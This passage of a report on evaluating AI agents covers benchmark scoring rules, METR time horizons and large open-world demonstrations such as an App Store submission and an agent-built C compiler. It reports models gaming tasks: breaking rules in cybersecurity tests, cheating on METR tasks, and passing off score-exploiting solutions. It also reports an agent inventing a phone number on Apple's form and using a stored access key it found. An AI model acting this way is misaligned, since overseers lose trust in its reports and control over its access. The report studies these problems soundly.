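| Muse Wonder Full | 9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.5% | – |

Equal weighting hides how much the results vary by field. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini scored above zero in finance, so Opus 5.5 must have averaged nearly 15% in the other nine fields. Its 12% average therefore overstates how well it did in law and may greatly understate how well it did in chip design.

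Safety filters, which are meant to block dangerous requests but sometimes block legitimate ones, also affected the order. SemiAnalysis believes that filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra on tests of cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Without those three fields, Astra comes first. Gemini led in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributes to its looser filters.

Suppose a model completes 15% of the tasks in eight fields and refuses everything in the other three. It scores 10.9% overall and ranks below a model that completes 12% everywhere. A company that designs circuits should still choose the first model, because the refusals don't affect its work, but a company that tests its clients' security should take them into account.

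Each model also ran in its developer's own harness where possible, so the ranking compares combinations of model and harness. Cost further complicates the ranking, since a completed task cost roughly $430 with Opus 5.5 and $150 with Gemini, counting failed attempts.

### Everyday errands in five harnesses

Most people bring smaller requests to an assistant. *ShellBench* takes its 100 tasks from common themes in more than 10 million requests by real users. Each task comes with a folder of old emails, receipts and saved web pages, typically 188 files, some of them out of date. In November 2026, twelve models attempted each task in five harnesses, three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One of the 60 model and harness pairs was not possible, which left 53,100 runs.

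In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant for four friends. A saved page lists one candidate as open, but according to a later email, it has a private party that evening. Another has a reservation available, but at its more distant branch. The agent must also give the exact files behind its decision on budget and timing.

The agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts (98%), but only 152 attempts (29%) passed. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. The 331 attempts that failed solely because they did not name all the required files scored zero, the same as an attempt that sent the four friends to a closed restaurant.

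The researchers recalculated the scores without the criteria about naming sources and avoiding out-of-date information. Every model's score rose, by between 8.5 and 23.5 percentage points. The best score went from 62.5% to 74.7% and the worst from 18.8% to 38.4%. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, so the scoring rule seems to affect the scores on this benchmark more than the ranking.

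Safety criteria, such as not revealing a private calendar entry in a reply to a clinic, also lower the pass rate. Agents met every correctness criterion in 49% of the runs but passed only 44%, because about a tenth of the otherwise correct runs failed on safety. Some safety criteria partly measure completeness. Among the tasks chosen for publication, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan for collecting a child from school, so an answer that never mentions the child fails it.

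The three leading models are nearly level:

| Model | Passed | Estimated cost per run | Best harness | Worst harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | $1.10 | 65.3% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | $0.83 | 65.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | $0.19 | 64.7% | 53.2% |

Astra leads Sol by 1.1 points, but changing Astra's harness moves its score by 9.9 points. Across the eleven models that ran in every harness, the choice of model explains 96% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness less than 1%, but some of those models are very weak. Among the five best, the choice of model explains 66% and the choice of harness 17%, with the rest due to particular pairings of model and harness and to chance. The figures for the top five are more relevant to a buyer choosing between leading models.

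Some of the worst pairings of model and harness seem to result from missing files rather than poor judgement. Gemini 4 Carbon passed about 54% of its runs in Pi and Claude Code, and 60% to 64% in the other three harnesses. In both Pi and Claude Code, about 13% of its runs left no files. Without those runs, its pass rates would be about 63% and 62%. Missing files cannot explain Astra's drop in Claude Code, where fewer than 1% of its runs left none.

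GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks and was also one of the models tested. When people graded a sample of 278 criteria, they agreed with it 90% of the time. They confirmed 94% of its passes but only 80% of its fails. Because one failed criterion fails the whole run, a mistaken fail affects the results more than a mistaken pass. In a separate check, the grader judged 40 unchanged pieces of work again and switched its verdict between pass and fail on six of them. These checks don't rule out a slight preference for OpenAI's models, which would be enough to erase Astra's narrow lead over Fable. Several of the researchers also maintain OpenClaw, which had the highest average of the five harnesses, though by only 0.01 points.

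A different scoring rule can account for disagreement between graders. In a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis uses three language models as judges and scores each task by the share of judges that pass the answer on every criterion. If two of the three pass it, the task earns two thirds of a point. But if the answer contains an important invented fact, the task scores zero.

### The order of models and the level of success

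When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Briefcase, it compared models' ratings on the new test with their values on its composite index, which did not yet include the test. Models with higher index values generally had higher ratings, though GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 did better than their index values suggested, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse. The best model met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, which nobody could have inferred from the index.

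Near the top, the order is much less dependable. Three models have values on version 4.3 of the index and can be placed on the later leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. Two of them also took GDPx. The ranks below are among these models only:

| Model | Index, version 4.3 | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 (tied first) | 1669 (first) | 8.5% (second) |
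| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (tied first) | Outside the top 15 entries, so below 1653 (third) | 9.6% (first) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 (third) | 1653 (second) | – |

Even this comparison makes the index look better than it should, because version 4.3 included AA-Briefcase as a component. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 show the same pattern. They nearly tied on the Epoch index, but each led on a different kind of work. Opus 4.6 did far better on Palisade's task, while Sun and colleagues found GPT-5.4 ahead by 20.5% to 14.1% on *Agents' Last Exam*, with both models in OpenClaw.

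Realistic tests can disagree with each other as well. Six models appear both in *ShellBench* and among the top entries for AA-Briefcase:

| Model | AA-Briefcase v1.1, best entry | *ShellBench*, all effort levels | *ShellBench*, highest effort level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1811 | 37.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1796 | 47.0% | 52.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1781 | 61.9% | 63.5% |
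| Muse Wonder Full | 1729 | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1672 | 35.4% | 43.1% |
| Muse Wonder | 1659 | 39.7% | 42.7% |

Sonnet 5.5 leads on AA-Briefcase but comes ninth of twelve in the overall results of the other test. Among these six models, the rank correlation between the first two columns of results is only 0.14. Much of the difference comes from effort settings. The AA-Briefcase entries are mostly for models at maximum effort, while the overall pass rates average three effort levels, and Sonnet gained 19 points between its lowest and its highest. When only the highest level is counted, the correlation rises to 0.77, and the rankings differ only in the order of the three Claude models. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but a buyer comparing two leaderboards should check the effort settings before concluding that the tests measure different things.

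### Success by cheating

Tamindir reports that in GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 attempts at cybersecurity work. An evaluator must decide whether a result obtained that way counts as a success, and that decision can change a score more than any of the rules above.

The sharpest example is METR's time horizon. METR measures how long skilled people need for each of its tasks and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

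chance of success = σ(*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch index, and *β* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the model spends on it.

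For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon is about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheated. In human working time, the estimates range from a day and a half to nearly seven weeks.

An invented example shows how the same attempts can produce such different numbers. Suppose a model tries a 20-hour task ten times, solving it without cheating four times, cheating three times and failing three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. With *β* at 0.5, the formula turns these rates into horizons of about 11, 30 and 65 hours. Because the scale is logarithmic, a moderate change in the success rate multiplies the horizon. The highest estimates are also less certain because they depend on extending the curve to tasks much longer than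 most of those METR can test.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a firm that would have to throw the work away. But it can understate ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. Discarding the attempts instead assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. If models cheat mostly when a task is too hard for them, they would have failed most of the discarded attempts, and the estimate is too high.

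## Single large demonstrations: what one success or failure proves

METR has few tasks long enough to test a model that can work for weeks, and more would be expensive. If two skilled people each did 50 tasks of 32 hours for comparison, they would need 3,200 hours in total. Much of the public evidence about jobs of that size therefore comes from demonstrations in which agents attempt one large project, usually once.

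### Five criteria

Here is how two demonstrations fare on the five criteria by which Kapoor and colleagues recognise an open-world evaluation. Both count as one, although the compiler's agents worked in a sandbox:

| Criterion | Publishing an iPhone app | Building a C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works in a live setting, with real users or services | Yes, with Apple's reviewers | No, in a sandbox without internet access |
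| The job would take a person days or weeks | Yes, including the review | Yes |
| There is one task, or a few | Yes | Yes |
| People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluators judge mainly by studying what the agent did | Yes | Yes, alongside automatic tests |

When Anthropic had agents look for security flaws in the Firefox browser, its main aim was to get the flaws fixed. Kapoor and colleagues count such a project as an evaluation only if its organisers systematically document what the agent did and publish the account.

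### An app in Apple's store

The app was the first experiment of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that Kapoor and colleagues started to run open-world evaluations regularly. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had a virtual Mac and its own email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. Setting these up took the researchers about eight hours and $50.

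The app was simple because the demonstration was meant to test the steps after programming. A SWE-bench task ends when the code passes its tests. To publish an app, a developer must also obtain certificates that identify its maker, prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy on a public web page and answer Apple's compliance questions. Apple's reviewers may then ask for changes, and the developer can't control how long the review takes.

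The agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking every few minutes whether Apple had decided. Partway through, without being told to, the agent cut the cost of these checks from $35 to $3 an hour. It did this by keeping shorter notes and passing the checks to helper agents that did not need the full record. At the earlier rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

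The agent made two errors. It could not find login details that the researchers had given it, and asked for help. After a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored access key and used that instead. It also invented a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. The researchers discovered this only when they later read the logs. They had told the agent they would judge it on how often it needed avoidable help, which may have encouraged it to make up a number instead of asking.

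People intervened five times, but only one intervention, for a lost login, was the agent's fault. Apple's rules or technical barriers required some of the others, such as approving a login on a second device. Another was a restart after OpenClaw, the agent's harness, crashed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the harness for the crash was a judgement call, and a buyer who planned to use OpenClaw would have to count the crash.

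The finished app works, although its sound switch does nothing and its store page has a badly formatted screenshot. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial did not test how the agent would respond to a rejection. The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it. A spammer would need to set up the agent only once and could then submit app after app.

### A compiler, a browser and a web toolkit

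Other demonstrations have involved much more programming. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

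The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the harness. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added checks to stop faulty changes. When the agents reached Linux, all 16 ran into the same fault and overwrote each other's repairs. He solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files and the new compiler handle the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to be in the files given to the new compiler, so different agents could work on different files. The word "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is therefore warranted, because the agents might never have compiled Linux without an expert who saw why they were stuck.

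The compiler still needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Linux allows 32 kilobytes for that stage, and the agents' version took more than 60. The programs the compiler produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Kapoor and colleagues mention a user's complaint that, as supplied, it could not compile "hello world", traditionally the first program a beginner writes. But Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has long experience of building compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

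A month earlier, the software company Cursor had agents write a web browser. Lin, the engineer in charge, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they produced more than a million lines of code in close to a week. He could stop a run but not steer it, and his contribution was the harness that coordinated the agents. In his first design, 20 agents got as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. He then divided them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that this let about 2,000 agents work at once.

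The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly. It could not run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because the agents had switched off their unfinished version. The agents had used existing software for parts of the browser, including some of the page layout, although Cursor described it as built from scratch. Lin told Willison that his instructions had not specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. One user reported that the code failed to build, with 32 errors. Lin had let the agents leave small errors for a while so they could work faster, which may explain some of these. He did not intend the browser to be a finished product.

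Its cost is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues estimate it at $10,000 to $50,000, based on about 3 billion tokens, but Lin writes of "trillions of tokens". A status screen he showed Willison listed about 13 billion tokens for one group of agents after 46 hours, so the 3 billion figure is probably too low.

People's earlier work can contribute as much to a project as their help during it. In February 2026, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular toolkit for making websites, in about a week for $1,100. The company reported that the new version covered 94% of the original's functions. Kapoor and colleagues note that later analyses found security weaknesses and pointed out how much the project owed to tests and software that people had already written. A firm whose old program has no such tests should not expect the same result at that price.

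### Two research papers, both rejected

Research rarely comes with a test that an agent can use to check whether it has succeeded. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a later CRUX experiment on such work. It used the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not find the answers online. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that a model is receiving a different kind of data than it was built for. An agent tried to answer each question and write a paper about it, and one of the original researchers graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

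Each agent ran Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate computing budget. The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Before the trial, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix.

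Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own early ones, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each agent could ask another AI agent to review its drafts, and in fifteen rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

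The agents failed even though the researchers repaired a fault in the harness, gave them an extra day and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. To check whether OpenClaw or Opus caused the failure, the researchers repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The new agent had most of the same problems, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harsher than usual. Anonymous review has problems too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the main researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which could have affected how they designed the trial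 and read its results. They have published the reviews so other experts can check the judgements, and they plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models.

### What one result can establish

The app trial shows that Opus 4.6 can get a simple app into Apple's store with this harness, budget and amount of help, but not how often it would succeed. A single result is consistent with almost any success rate. An agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding on its first, and an agent that succeeds on 95% has the same chance of failing.

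Success at a long job is still better evidence of skill than one correct answer to a short question. If a job has 200 steps that must all work, an agent that gets each one right 98% of the time, after any corrections, will finish fewer than 2% of its attempts. An agent that does finish is probably more reliable than that on each step. But the next job may have different steps, so finishing this one is weak evidence of how the agent will do on the next.

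Demonstrations also cannot rank models. Lin preferred GPT-5.2 for long projects, having found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Carlini's harness started a new session whenever Claude stopped, so stopping early mattered much less. The two projects also differed in their tasks and used different versions of Claude, so comparing the browser with the compiler does not show which company's model is better at long work.

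A failure does not prove inability, because the same agent may succeed with more help. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude Code and Codex tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed when left alone, and tried to pass off solutions that exploited the scoring. Claude Code succeeded when people guided it. Its earlier failure showed that it could not do the job unaided on that occasion, which matters to someone who wants to leave an agent unattended. The same result would have misled someone who wanted to know what an expert could achieve with the agent.

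Failures also go out of date as models improve. Carlini gave the compiler project to each new model in the Claude 4 Opus series. Early ones could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 then produced one that compiled Linux.

The rejected research papers are stronger evidence than a single failure, because the same problems appeared with two questions, two models and two harnesses. The unspent budgets also make it less likely that Opus failed for lack of money. But there were only three main runs, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

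### How a published success can mislead

Readers usually hear about successes. Suppose 20 teams each try a project once with an agent that has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 64%, and if only the successful teams publish, the agent will look much better than it is. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written research papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. In one case where the number of submissions was public, a workshop anonymously reviewed three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2, and one scored high enough for acceptance.

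CRUX has published its failed research trial as well as its successful app, but it cannot make other teams do the same. Even its own results depend on which attempts readers count. Before the main research runs, the team tried both questions with Opus 4.8's reasoning turned off, and the papers were so poor that it did not send them to the reviewers. The team disclosed these pilot runs. If it had not, and the later papers had been good, readers would have thought the agents succeeded on the first attempt.

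Kapoor and colleagues recommend such dry runs because they expose faults in the harness before the real trial. The two dry runs for the app stopped before submission, so the agent had not practiced getting through Apple's review. A dry run of the whole job would have made the later success less representative of what a new user could expect.

Evaluators also need to record why people stepped in, not just how often. Carlini's comparison with GCC deserves much more of the credit than restarting a crashed program would, because it gave the agents a new way to find their mistakes, while a restart gives an agent no information about its task. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed other open-world evaluations and found that almost all lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what they measured, a record of human help, public logs, or a report of costs alongside results.

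Much of the disagreement about the compiler and the browser comes from unclear aims. Both were impressive as tests of whether agents can work productively for days or weeks, but poor as products. A team can avoid this confusion by stating beforehand what will count as success and what it would show. The criterion for the app was publication, which is easy to check but did not require the sound switch to work.

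An agent with internet access may find a published solution instead of working one out. This matters little to a buyer whose agent will also have internet access, but it makes the result a poor predictor of how the agent would do on problems nobody has solved. Carlini's agents had no internet access, but they may still have benefited from public compilers such as GCC, whose code could have been in the model's training data. Unpublished research questions avoid most of this problem, but each can be used only until its answer appears online.

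Logs can reveal undisclosed help, copied solutions and invented phone numbers, but few people could read them all. The compiler agents produced 140 million tokens, or roughly 105 million words, which would take 7,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators therefore search the logs with language models, which can miss things. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of the app trial so that others could look for what they had overlooked. Outsiders can use them to check the account of what happened, but not to find out whether it would happen again. The researchers also recommend having a second agent watch the first as it works, because reading the logs afterwards cannot stop it from sending false information.

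### Ruling out a capability

The difference between "did not" and "cannot" matters most for safety. AI companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that it lacks certain dangerous abilities, and they have often used low test scores as evidence. But a low score alone doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. The harness may have limited the model's performance, as ARC Prize's standard one did with GPT-6 Astra, or the budget may have been too small. For example, a test that allowed $10 per task would not have shown that agents could build a compiler for $20,000.

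A test that a model passes easily can no longer provide reassurance. Kapoor and colleagues note that Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". The company had already met this problem with Opus 4.6, when it surveyed 16 of its own researchers to decide whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. They said no. They knew the work well, but outsiders may be reluctant to rely on a developer's employees for such a judgement.

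Large demonstrations cannot rule out an ability either. To be 95% confident that an agent's success rate is below 1%, evaluators would need about 300 attempts with no successes, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. This would cost $900,000 at $3,000 per attempt, or $6 million at the compiler's price. Even a 1% success rate may be too high if an attacker loses little by failing and nobody notices the failures, because 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. The estimate would also apply only to the model, harness and budget tested.

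Safety decisions do not require absolute proof, however, and some failures are much more reassuring than others. If experts give an agent a good harness, more money than an attacker is likely to have and help with incidental obstacles, and it still fails repeatedly at an unavoidable step, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability for now. Narrow tests can strengthen that evidence by helping to show why the agent fails. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) welcomes projects like CRUX but defends harder reasoning benchmarks for this reason, since an agent may fail at a whole job because it cannot reason through one problem along the way.

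Evaluators would have to repeat this work whenever a better model or harness appeared. One well-documented success could overturn their conclusion, even if every benchmark score was still low.
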